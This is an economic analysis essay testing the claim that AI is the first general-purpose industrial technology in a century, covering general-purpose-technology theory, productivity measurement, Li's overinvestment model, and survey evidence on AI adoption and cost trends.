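# Is AI the first general-purpose industrial technology in a century, and what infrastructure do such technologies need?

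## The claim and what would test it

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. Economists often shorten the phrase to GPT, which stands for something else in the names of OpenAI's models.

Company leaders, government officials and commentators increasingly put artificial intelligence in this class, and they point to the construction going on around it. A data centre is a building or campus of networked computers with its own power and cooling systems; the AI buildout is the current construction of data centres, their power supply and the computing equipment inside them. In its strongest form the argument runs that AI is the first general-purpose industrial technology in a century, the first since electrification, and that technologies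 of this kind need very large investment. That is really three propositions:

- AI is a general-purpose technology.
- Nothing comparable appeared in the past hundred years.
- General-purpose technologies require heavy investment in power, networks and capital.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. AI could easily be a general-purpose technology without being the first in a century. The AI buildout is direct evidence only about the need for investment, though people often offer it as proof of the whole argument. Even if every general-purpose technology needed enormous physical infrastructure, other technologies could need it too. Aluminium smelting, for example, uses huge amounts of electricity but isn't considered a general-purpose technology.

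### Who says what

Different people have supplied different parts of the full claim. At the 2026 World Economic Forum in Davos, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called AI the foundation of "the largest infrastructure buildout in human history", according to *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, Nvidia's own account of the session. Huang described AI as a cake with five layers (energy, chips and computing, cloud data centres, models, applications) and said that countries should treat it like electricity or roads. Nvidia sells the chips that fill the data centres. Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock, who shared the stage, recommended the buildout to pension funds, and BlackRock earns its fees by investing such money.

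The comparison with the Industrial Revolution has official backing from the White House's own economists. In the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), they ask whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence, the first being the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Their wording is fairly careful. They write that people often compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, and they concede that its future impact is uncertain. The estimates they collect of AI's eventual effect on GDP (the value of everything an economy produces in a year) run from about 1% to more than 45%. They are bolder in a line in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), which refers to AI's "parallels to the Industrial Revolution". The report is also advocacy. It closes with a review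 of President Trump's AI policies, as does the version published in April as a book chapter, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, comes nearest to claiming that AI is the first such technology in a century. In a letter to the White House science office, its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), wrote of a "once-in-a-century opportunity" to strengthen the economy and called AI "the most consequential technology since electricity itself". Both phrases recur in OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), a public post from the same day. A year earlier, OpenAI (2024) had called AI as foundational as electricity. The comparison in the letter ranks AI above computers but doesn't rule out computers as a general-purpose technology. Later in the letter, Lehane places AI in a line of inventions that starts with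 the wheel and includes the transistor and the internet. He was asking the government for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, tax credits that would cover AI data centres, and grants and loans for the factories that supply them.

At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that nothing since the railroads of the 1800s had matched the scale of the AI buildout, which he called "a new industrial revolution". He put American spending at about $800 billion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to the Free Press Journal's *US AI Infrastructure Investment Set To Surpass $1.4 Trillion Next Year* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the same event that much more infrastructure would have to be built even if efficiency improved greatly, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. The American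 hosts were also urging other governments not to write new AI rules. That position largely matches what the biggest AI companies want, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

Several writers who are convinced that AI is a general-purpose technology contradict the claim that it is the first in a century. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an essay for the IMF's magazine, Niall Kishtainy (2025) associates the earlier industrial revolutions with steam, then electricity, then information and communications technology in the late twentieth century. AI would be the fourth. Microsoft's *The next great GPT*, a company post from 2024, lists electricity and personal computers as AI's predecessors. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar titled a piece *AI is the third general purpose technology in a century*. The economist Charles Jones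 calls AI "in some sense" just the latest in a series that includes electricity, semiconductors and the internet, but adds that automating intelligence may have broader effects than any of them.

Kishtainy writes popular economics and Jones is an academic, so neither has an AI product to sell. Microsoft does, and Azhar sells sessions to company leadership teams. So a commercial interest in AI does not by itself lead people to call it the "first in a century". Whether they do may depend more on what they want. Microsoft was arguing for training and wide adoption, for which the personal computer is a useful precedent, while OpenAI wanted power plants and compared AI to electricity.

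### Money, power and energy

Capital expenditure is spending on assets meant to last more than a year. For a data centre, that includes the building, transformers, cooling plant and chips, but not electricity or wages. Because prices rise and economies grow, the usual way to compare such spending across long periods is as a share of GDP, which is a year's spending divided by the value of everything the economy produced that year. Sacks's $800 billion is roughly 2.5% of an American economy that produces a little over $30 trillion a year. The Council of Economic Advisers puts American railroad investment at 0.2% of GDP in 1830, 0.9% in 1839 and a maximum of 2.6% in 1854. If the two sets of figures cover comparable things, Sacks's "equal scale" is about right for 2026, and Huang's "largest in human history" is true in dollars but not obviously as a share of GDP.

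A contribution to growth is easy to confuse with a share of GDP, but it depends on how much spending rose. The Council's economists report that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and they liken this to the railroads. If AI investment goes from 1% of GDP to 2% in a year, it adds about a percentage point to growth. If it then stays at 2%, it adds next to nothing the year after, even though just as many data centres are being built. The economists more or less admit the mismatch in a footnote, where they write that they could not find the same statistic for railroads and give investment shares instead.

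Electricity figures need similar care. A gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 megawatts (MW), is a rate of supply or use, like the speed of a car. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount, like the distance driven. OpenAI's Stargate programme is a commitment to build 10 GW of data centres for $500 billion. At full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, those data centres would use 87.6 TWh, or 8.76 TWh per gigawatt. Actual use is lower because data centres do not always draw their full rated power. Power plants, especially solar farms, also generate less than their ratings would allow. Lehane describes the 429 GW of generating capacity that China added in 2024 as more than half of global "electricity growth", but that figure measures the maximum rate at which the new plants could supply electricity, not the amount they generated.

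### Three meanings of "industrial"

The answer depends most on what "industrial" means. It might mean *used in industry*, in factories, mines and utilities, and in that sense AI has barely started. Goldman Sachs's head of industrials told Axios that "we're only just beginning" to see its effect on industrial businesses. The bank, which earns money from deals, presents this as an opportunity and forecasts a wave of investment outside software, which accounts for less than 0.5% of world GDP (Axios, *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy*, 2026). Singhal, Kortis and Mischke (2026) are less optimistic in *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom*, arguing that AI has yet to reshape investment across the broader industrial economy.

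"Industrial" might instead mean *dependent on heavy physical plant*, a definition AI easily meets. A 2026 article in the IMF's magazine describes the current wave of AI as unusually capital-intensive. It likens AI to electricity because both need continuous investment in grids and hardware, whereas social media and digital commerce grew on existing networks. The article cites an estimate of $6.7 trillion in data-centre capital expenditure worldwide by 2030. (Goldman's figure of $7.6 trillion covers 2026 to 2031 and includes power, so the two figures measure different things.) OpenAI's talk of modernising America's "industrial base" also fits this sense of the word, because it refers to industries that make transformers and cable for AI, whether or not they use AI themselves.

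The most ambitious reading, *comparable in effect with an industrial revolution*, is also the hardest to check. Anthropic, another AI developer, has published scenarios in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the spread of broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5%. Anthropic's middle scenario, which it labels "substantial", is therefore close to a boom that many people remember, and few would call growth at that rate an industrial revolution unless it lasted for decades. The effects could also be harmful. Wright (2026), in *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution*, describes an open letter in which economists and AI experts use the comparison as a warning. Wright lists sharper inequality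 and mechanised warfare among the things that came with the factory and the locomotive.

The meaning of "industrial" also determines which earlier technologies AI should be compared with. If it means requiring heavy plant, much of the software of the past few decades is excluded and "first in a century" is easier to defend, although motor vehicles and the internet may still count because they needed roads and cable. If it means having comparable economic effects, the computer is the obvious rival. Using the first meaning to describe AI and the second to describe its importance conflates two different claims.

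### What would count for and against

Evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology would be use across most sectors, new products and working methods in those sectors, and productivity growth that stays higher for many years. This persistence separates a general-purpose technology from an ordinary good invention. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) points out that some innovations raise productivity growth only until the market is saturated. An earlier version (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but did not keep it growing faster. If AI's effect fades in the same way, or if its use stays concentrated in programming and a few office jobs, the claim will be in serious doubt. Spending on data centres cannot settle the question, because investors can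 also spend heavily on a narrow technology.

Timing makes this hard to apply. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. They also find that its effects on aggregate productivity look small so far, that most firms use it lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in American productivity mostly predates it. Supporters of the claim can reply that steam was slow too. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came only after 1830, because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy. That reply is fair in 2026, but it can't hold indefinitely. Kishtainy expects AI to pay off faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did, so a decade of deep use across most sectors with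 no lasting rise in productivity growth would be strong evidence against the claim.

The claim that there has been "nothing comparable in a hundred years" is much easier to refute, since a single counterexample is enough, provided AI and its rivals face the same test. AI can't qualify on its promise while the computer has to show measured productivity gains, or the other way round. The claim survives only if every candidate since electrification fails a test that AI passes. The lists that Kishtainy, Microsoft and Jones give don't disprove it, because a list is only a classification, but they suggest that few people who use the term seriously would defend it. OpenAI's weaker version, that AI matters more than anything since electricity, could still be true. Checking it means comparing the size of effects, most of which have not happened yet.

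A technology can attract investment in infrastructure that it turns out not to need, so investment alone does not show that the infrastructure is required. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *While everyone watched chatbots, America’s next industrial revolution arrived* (2026) states that industrial revolutions begin when a breakthrough technology attracts capital and requires new infrastructure. If that is part of the definition, data centres cannot also be independent evidence that a revolution has begun. Better evidence that such technologies require new infrastructure would be earlier ones that stalled wherever the networks were missing, or AI customers going unserved today because chips and power are short. Evidence against the claim would be a general-purpose technology that spread mostly over existing networks, efficiency gains large enough to prove Altman wrong, or finished data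 centres standing idle.

A new technology yields little without what economists call complementary investment, which is spending on equipment, networks, skills and reorganisation. Power lines are only one part of it. Azhar recounts that when American manufacturers first wired their factories in the 1890s, most of them put one large electric motor where the steam engine had stood and left the machines where they were. Although these factories had electricity, their productivity barely changed for some thirty years, until engineers spread small motors along the production line. If AI follows the same course, it will need heavy investment, but much of the missing investment will be in customers' offices and workshops, which a count of data centres would not include.

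## Theory: what makes a technology general-purpose and why it may need infrastructure

### The original criteria

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg built the first formal model of general-purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995). Their three criteria for such a technology are wide use, continual improvement and further invention in the sectors that use it. They called the third "innovational complementarity". For example, a better electric motor makes it more worthwhile to design new machine tools, which in turn make it more worthwhile to improve the motor.

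This mutual benefit creates an incentive problem for both sides. The company that makes the motor can charge for it, but much of the value of the new tools goes to toolmakers and their customers, so the company spends too little on improving motors. Toolmakers have a similar problem. When they find new uses for motors, they enlarge the market and help pay for the next, better motor, which their competitors and firms in unrelated trades can also buy. Because neither side captures the full benefit of its inventions, both invent less, and later, than would be best for the economy as a whole.

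Uncertainty makes waiting even more attractive. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) points out that a technology that changes quickly is hard to predict, so potential users may hold back, and so may those who would supply the skills, infrastructure and standards. In this theory the usual danger is underinvestment, whereas the debate about data centres is over whether companies are building too many.

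### A stricter list and its critics

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, who have worked on the concept since the 1990s, ask for more. In their review of the field, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six characteristics:

1. The technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers do with the chips they help to design.
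2. It enables many inventions that would otherwise be impossible or uneconomic.
3. Some of those inventions transform the economy, and often politics and society too.
4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has a wide array of applications.
6. It starts out crude and becomes more complex.

The fourth condition excludes many useful technologies. But the list is broader than most definitions in one respect, because a technology with a single use can qualify if nearly every sector needs that use. The railway, the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship qualify this way. Some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution, while others list many more. Anyone who says that AI is the first in a century has to specify which kind of list they are using.

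The economic historian Alexander Field (2011) questioned whether the category is useful. He argued that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have a huge effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has general uses and hardly any effect. If generality doesn't reliably indicate importance, it isn't obvious why a theory of growth should sort technologies by generality. Field doubted that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common for general lessons to be drawn from them. He also objected that theorists had treated the dynamo as the critical invention in commercial electric power, when it was the steam turbine.

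Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen has many close substitutes and so fails their fourth condition. They say the cotton gin doesn't count against their definition either, because they never claimed that only general-purpose technologies matter. They answer the complaint that the boundary is vague by pointing out that economists also sort markets into monopolies and oligopolies, although the number of firms varies more or less continuously. They partly concede the point about the dynamo, admitting that their earlier book seems to emphasize one invention of 1867 too much. They now define the technology of electricity as an evolving body of knowledge about generating and distributing it.

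Bekar and colleagues leave any effect on the wider economy out of their definition, so that economists can ask when general-purpose technologies raise growth and when they don't. This makes growth harder to explain, and other economists do include such an effect. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, for instance, require a "protracted aggregate impact". In Carlaw and Lipsey's simulations, the arrival of a new general-purpose technology had no consistent link with faster or slower growth, since several were usually developing at once and their effects tended to cancel out. Growth did eventually stop when no new ones arrived. They therefore claim that these technologies keep growth going, which is very hard to check against one country's GDP because it depends on what would have happened without them.

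Field's objection weakens the definition of a general-purpose technology but does not refute the concept. AI could meet this weaker definition even if growth did not visibly accelerate.

It is also hard to show that a technology does *not* qualify. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) concluded from patent data that electricity did not fit the usual definitions, because later inventors cited electrical patents across a narrower range of industries than chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues answer that people who patented radios or household machines typically had no reason to mention electricity, however much their inventions depended on it. This seems right. But they also argue that a general statement such as "X is a general-purpose technology" can be proved but never disproved, just as failing to find an angel does not prove there are none. A sceptic could fairly say that this is what was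 wrong with the category all along. Bekar and colleagues propose testing narrower statements, limited to a time and place. For AI, that might mean asking whether most sectors of a particular economy use it by a particular year for things they could not do otherwise.

### Where the need for infrastructure comes from

Neither the three criteria nor the six characteristics include power plants, networks or large sums of capital. The closest is the cluster of supporting technologies, which for electricity includes transmission lines, but a supporting technology can be something as small as a new programming language.

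Two examples from Bekar and colleagues show that general-purpose technologies vary in how much infrastructure they need. Lasers meet all six conditions in their view, and are used in astronomy, shops and hospitals, but they required no major structural change in the economy. The three-masted ship needed ports, docks, warehouses and fortified bases, and merchants greatly improved joint-stock companies and marine insurance to finance the risky ventures. Showing that a technology is general-purpose is therefore not enough to justify heavy investment, and economists have offered roughly three separate arguments for it.

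Most technologies have to be built into new equipment before they do anything, which economists call embodiment. Geng Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, uses fertiliser as the contrasting case in *Learning By Investing* (2007): a better one increases the harvest from the same land, farmers and tractors. In Robert Solow's classic 1959 model of embodiment, only the new equipment is more productive. Li assumes that new equipment can also improve the old, as when a car company installs computers to control its existing assembly lines. AI is partly embodied. Running a model for more people takes more chips, but a better model can run on the same chips, rather as better fertiliser works on the same land.

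A technology may also need infrastructure because it depends on a network. A telephone is useless without lines and other subscribers, so somebody has to build the lines before most of the demand exists. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) emphasises network effects, meaning that the value of something rises as more people use it. These effects often accompany physical networks but are distinct from them. A messaging app, for example, can have strong network effects while running entirely over cables that others laid years before. AI services also reach most of their users over the existing internet, and the physical network most likely to hold AI back is the electricity grid that supplies the data centres.

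Firms that use the technology also have to reorganise. Kishtainy writes in his essay for the IMF that steam meant moving workers into factories, electrification meant revamping production lines, and information technology meant reshaping administration. Much of the money goes on training, software and managers' time, the kind of spending that national accounts are worst at recording.

### The productivity J-curve

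Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain. Statisticians calculate it as a remainder, so if they miss some output or capital, their productivity figure is wrong. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that general-purpose technologies cause these errors in a predictable order.

They give the example of a company that wants customers to order online. For a year or two, some of its employees write software, redesign procedures and teach customers to use the new system. Their wages count as a cost, but much of what they build doesn't count as output because the balance sheet doesn't record new ways of working, so measured productivity falls. Later the new system helps the company sell more. Since nobody recorded the system as capital, the remaining staff and equipment appear more productive than they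 are. The error in measured productivity growth therefore dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly tracing a letter J over time.

For a single type of capital, their formula for the error comes down to

error in measured productivity growth = s × m × (g_K − g_I)

where s is measured investment in the new technology as a share of output, m is the value of the unmeasured investment that accompanies each dollar of it, g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock and g_I is the growth rate of investment. Suppose investment is 2% of output, each dollar of equipment comes with two dollars of unmeasured training and redesign, investment is growing by 30% a year and the stock by 10%. The error is 0.02 × 2 × (0.10 − 0.30), or −0.8 percentage points. If productivity is really growing by 1.5% a year, the official figure will be 0.7%. Once investment levels off while the stock is still growing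 by 10%, the error becomes +0.4 points. When the two growth rates meet, it disappears, even though firms may still be making just as much unmeasured investment.

Nobody observes m directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If an extra dollar of some asset on a company's books goes with three dollars more of stock market value, they attribute the other two dollars to unmeasured assets, or to the cost and disruption of installing new assets. Research by Brynjolfsson and others in 2002 had put the market value associated with a dollar of computer equipment as high as $11.80, with a standard error of about $4. The 2018 estimates for research and development range from about $1.85 to $3 of market value per dollar.

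The corrections become large when added up over decades. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that adjusting for the unmeasured investment that goes with computer hardware and software puts the level of American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the difference comes from software. They wrote before chatbots and the present buildout, and judged the effect of AI at that time to be small but growing.

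The mechanism is convincing, and it is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a few years of poor productivity figures. The measurement is less convincing because it depends on the stock market valuing companies correctly. If investors overpay for companies that own a lot of AI equipment, the calculation will count the excess as hidden assets, so the method is least reliable during a boom, when people most want to use it.

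The J-curve can also be misused to explain away disappointing results, because productivity looks weak early on whether a technology is general-purpose or a disappointment. Telling the two apart would require direct evidence that firms are retraining staff and redesigning their work. Spending on data centres and chips is mostly not part of the unmeasured investment behind the J-curve, because statisticians already record it as capital.

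### How much capital: Li's model

*Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, July 2026), a Federal Reserve note, applies Li's 2007 model of the dot-com boom to AI. (The views are his own and not the Fed's.) It describes how perfectly rational investors can build too much physical capital when they know that a major technology has arrived but not how big it is.

Before the technology arrives, the economy has capital K₀ and produces K₀^α. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital; with α = 1/3, a 1% increase in capital raises output by about a third of 1%. The new technology can multiply productivity by A, so A = 1.2 means that the same capital and labour will eventually produce 20% more. At first nothing happens. Productivity rises only as companies install new capital, according to

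productivity = (K/K₀)^(1−α), until it reaches A.

The technology is fully in use when (K/K₀)^(1−α) = A. Writing K∗ for the capital stock at that point and solving for it gives

K∗/K₀ = A^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 1/3, the exponent is 3/2. If A is 1.2, capital has to rise to about 1.2^1.5 = 1.31 times its original level. If A is 1.3, it has to rise to about 1.48 times that level. So if investors build for 1.3 and A turns out to be 1.2, they end up with 13% more capital than they needed (1.48/1.31 = 1.13).

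Investors cannot avoid this by watching the results as they go, because output rises exactly in proportion to capital up to K∗, whatever the value of A. The table shows one possible path when the true value of A is 1.2 and capital and output both start at 100.

| Capital installed | Output | What investors can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | A is more than 1 |
| 110 | 110 | A is more than 1.07 |
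| 125 | 125 | A is more than 1.16 |
| 148 | 137 | A is 1.2, and they needed only 131 |

In this example, every round of investment looks fully successful until the last one. The first 31 units of capital add 31 units of output, but the next 17 add only about 5. The last unit earns about 4.6%, less than the 5% assumed necessary to make capital worth installing. The excess investment is costly, but output is still well above where it started.

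The formula for how much infrastructure a new technology needs is mostly a consequence of how Li set up the model. In a standard growth model with no embodiment, raising productivity by a factor of A eventually raises the capital stock by a factor of A^(1/(1−α)), because investment becomes more profitable. Li chose the productivity function so that the capital needed to put the technology to use would equal this amount. The model is useful for thinking about timing and mistakes, but it provides no independent evidence that AI, or any other technology, needs a lot of capital.

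### When rational investors overshoot

Investors in the model learn the true value of A only by going past K∗, so they have to overshoot somewhat. How far they overshoot depends on the size of the last step, which is small if investment has been slowing down and larger than any before it if investment has been speeding up.

Investment speeds up when good news raises expectations fast enough. In the 2007 paper, a sufficient condition is that however large investors already know A to be, they expect it to turn out more than twice that large. This holds, for example, if they believe that A follows a Pareto distribution (a pattern in which very large values are rare but not negligible) with an exponent between 1 and 2. With an exponent of 1.5, they always expect A to be three times the value they have confirmed so far. The 2026 note gives a related condition in terms of the hazard rate, which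 is roughly the chance that the technology's limit lies just ahead, given that investors haven't reached it yet. Investment accelerates if that chance falls more than proportionally as A rises.

These are strong conditions. Someone who has seen productivity rise by 20% would have to expect it eventually to rise by more than 140%. The investors in the table, who built for 1.3, were far less optimistic. Li acknowledges that less extreme beliefs can also lead to a boom, because new capital is valuable for what it reveals as well as for what it produces, but he didn't find a formula for the minimum optimism required. So the model shows that a rational boom and bust is possible, without showing that it is likely. Some people talk about AI as if its potential were almost unlimited, and if they are the ones investing, the condition is less far-fetched for AI than for most technologies.

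Delays make the excess larger. In the simplest version of the model, new capital takes one period to start working, so investors overbuild for one period at most. If construction takes several periods, projects already under way will continue to be completed after investors realise they have enough capital. In a version with cautious consumers and a sufficiently large technology, investment rises for up to nine years before it reverses.

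The investment can still be reasonable when it is made, because investors have allowed for the risk of building too much. Li does not think that the risk alone justifies curbing investment in advance. Li's argument is also compatible with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's worry about too little investment. They were writing about invention by makers and users who cannot capture all the benefits, while in Li's model a company keeps everything it earns from its own capital and learns nothing from anyone else's. AI could have both problems at once, with too many data centres and too little effort going into finding good uses for them.

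Some of the model's simplifications fit AI badly, including the assumption that capital never wears out. Li justifies it by arguing that replacement spending grows with the capital stock, so if investment accelerates in a model without depreciation, it will also accelerate in one with depreciation. That is reasonable for the boom, but depreciation matters a lot for what comes afterwards. Suppose that chips lose a quarter of their value each year and buildings lose 2.5%. If owners stop replacing them, a 13% surplus of chips will be gone in about five months, while the same surplus of buildings will last nearly five years. Fast depreciation is also expensive, because owners must keep buying chips just to maintain the same capacity.

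The model also has a single representative firm, which pays for the capital, uses the technology and observes its effect on output. In AI, a few very large companies own most of the data centres, and millions of customers use them. The owners see their own revenue, but this may be a poor guide to how productive their customers have become, especially if the owners are selling below cost to gain market share. They also watch one another closely. Li suggests that companies competing for a winner-takes-all prize could still produce an economy-wide boom. They could easily build a larger surplus than the model's single firm would, because several of them might each build enough for the whole market.

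A less obvious problem is that A is fixed. Investors don't know its size, and the investment boom ends when they discover it. A general-purpose technology, however, is supposed to keep improving. If A keeps rising, capital that is surplus this year may be useful in three years, provided it hasn't become obsolete. Improvement could also add to the surplus, if better software lets companies do the same work with fewer chips.

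### What theory leaves open

Theory cannot settle whether AI qualifies, partly because technologies qualify gradually. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but did not become one in any particular year. Promising technologies can also fail to qualify. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt them. It is unusually hard to measure how widely people use AI, because it can be part of almost any other technology. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the general-purpose technology framework suits AI badly. They add that traditional models treat new technologies as arriving from outside the economy, and so don't explain how those technologies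 emerge. Some newer models let a candidate develop inside the economy and possibly fail, but they can't predict which candidates will succeed.

The amount of capital needed is equally uncertain. In Li's model, capital and output have grown by the same percentage once investors have installed the right amount of capital. On this reasoning, the Council of Economic Advisers' range of GDP estimates would require the capital stock to grow by anywhere from about 1% to more than 45%. Even a precise figure would cover all the capital in the economy, from server racks to delivery vans, and the model can't be used to work out what share should be data centres.

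## Evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology

Most of the recent evidence concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Of the three criteria for a general-purpose technology, continual improvement is the easiest to show for AI, and further invention in the sectors that use it is the hardest. The third criterion is wide use, on which surveys disagree so much that one respectable source suggests few American firms use AI and another suggests most do.

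### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and about 20,000 typically answer. In the round covering late September and early October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied.

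That is low compared with most published figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce worked for firms that used AI.

These figures measure different things. Suppose an economy has 99 firms of five people and one firm of 505. If only the large firm uses AI, then 1% of firms use it, but just over half of all workers work for a firm that does. If 40 people in that firm use AI themselves, then 4% of workers use it. The American economy is similarly lopsided. 57% of firms employ fewer than five people, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees account for 56% of jobs.

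Allen thinks such differences in who is counted explain most of the disagreement, but they may explain less. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census Bureau's answers by employment, the AI use rate rose from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure and the executives' figure. Allen's other explanations probably matter too. Executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, and businesses answering the Census Bureau may leave out uses they consider trivial.

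Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. The reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled between the two versions, rising by 7.5 percentage points. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the rate among firms with at least 250 employees went from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026. Joining the two series would show a large increase in AI use that mostly comes from the change in wording. An executive order created a second break by leading the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" from 19 October 2026.

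Some of the highest figures come from samples that don't represent firms in general. Ramp, a business payments company, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents that result as more than half of "all businesses", but the figure covers only Ramp's customers. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

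Two other surveys have better samples. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted with central banks, of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries. The Real-Time Population Survey, summarised in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, uses a nationally representative sample of American adults.

| Who is counted | Share using AI | Period | Reported by |
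|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted equally | 24.6% | Sept–Oct 2026 | Kent Applied |
| US firms, weighted by employment | 32% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| US firms, weighted by employment, according to executives | 78% | Nov 2025 | Allen |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |
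| US workers who used it for work every day | 12% | Nov 2025 | Allen |

The low rate of daily use matters more for productivity than the disagreement about firms. In the Real-Time Population Survey, people used generative AI during 6.3% of American work hours. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged an hour and a half of AI use a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". According to their summary for the St. Louis Fed, in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but less than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

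AI use is also uneven across industries, but it extends well beyond software companies. In May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, against about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Health care, which has a reputation for adopting new technology slowly, was above the national average by the autumn, at 27.6%. These figures are not enough to show that most of the economy depends on AI as it does on electricity.

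### The pace compared with earlier technologies

People have taken up generative AI quickly by historical standards. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it about three years after the launch of ChatGPT, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. Their 2024 paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared technologies by the time since each one's first mass-market product. It found that generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer, and that its overall use had grown faster than that of either the personal computer or the internet.

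The comparison is somewhat biased in AI's favor. A family that wanted a personal computer in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, whereas anyone with a phone or a laptop could try ChatGPT for free on the day it came out. AI could spread this fast because the devices and networks from earlier technologies were already in place, so its early adoption is weak evidence that AI is as important as those technologies.

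### Improvement in capability and price

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the White House chapter on AI, that length doubled every seven months for six years. At that rate, it grew more than a thousandfold. By late 2025 the best models could handle tasks that would take a person a few hours, and METR's 2026 results, cited by Carollo and colleagues, show the length still increasing.

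The White House's economists also wrote, in a chapter published in April 2026, that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) could not yet complete substantive projects on their own. By September this was out of date, because OpenAI's agents had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

METR's measure is limited because a 50% success rate would be poor for most jobs, and software tasks are unusually easy to mark as passed or failed. Baily and colleagues point out that a more capable model raises productivity only if people can do more with it for the same cost, so they look at how much computing a given result requires and what that computing costs.

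Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that software progress halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024, or cut it by a factor of 2.8 each year. Carollo and colleagues cite a similar 2026 estimate, by Gundlach and co-authors, that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Hardware has improved more slowly but for longer. A $349 graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. The price of a trillion calculations a second therefore fell from about $1,160 to about $20, or by roughly a fifth each year.

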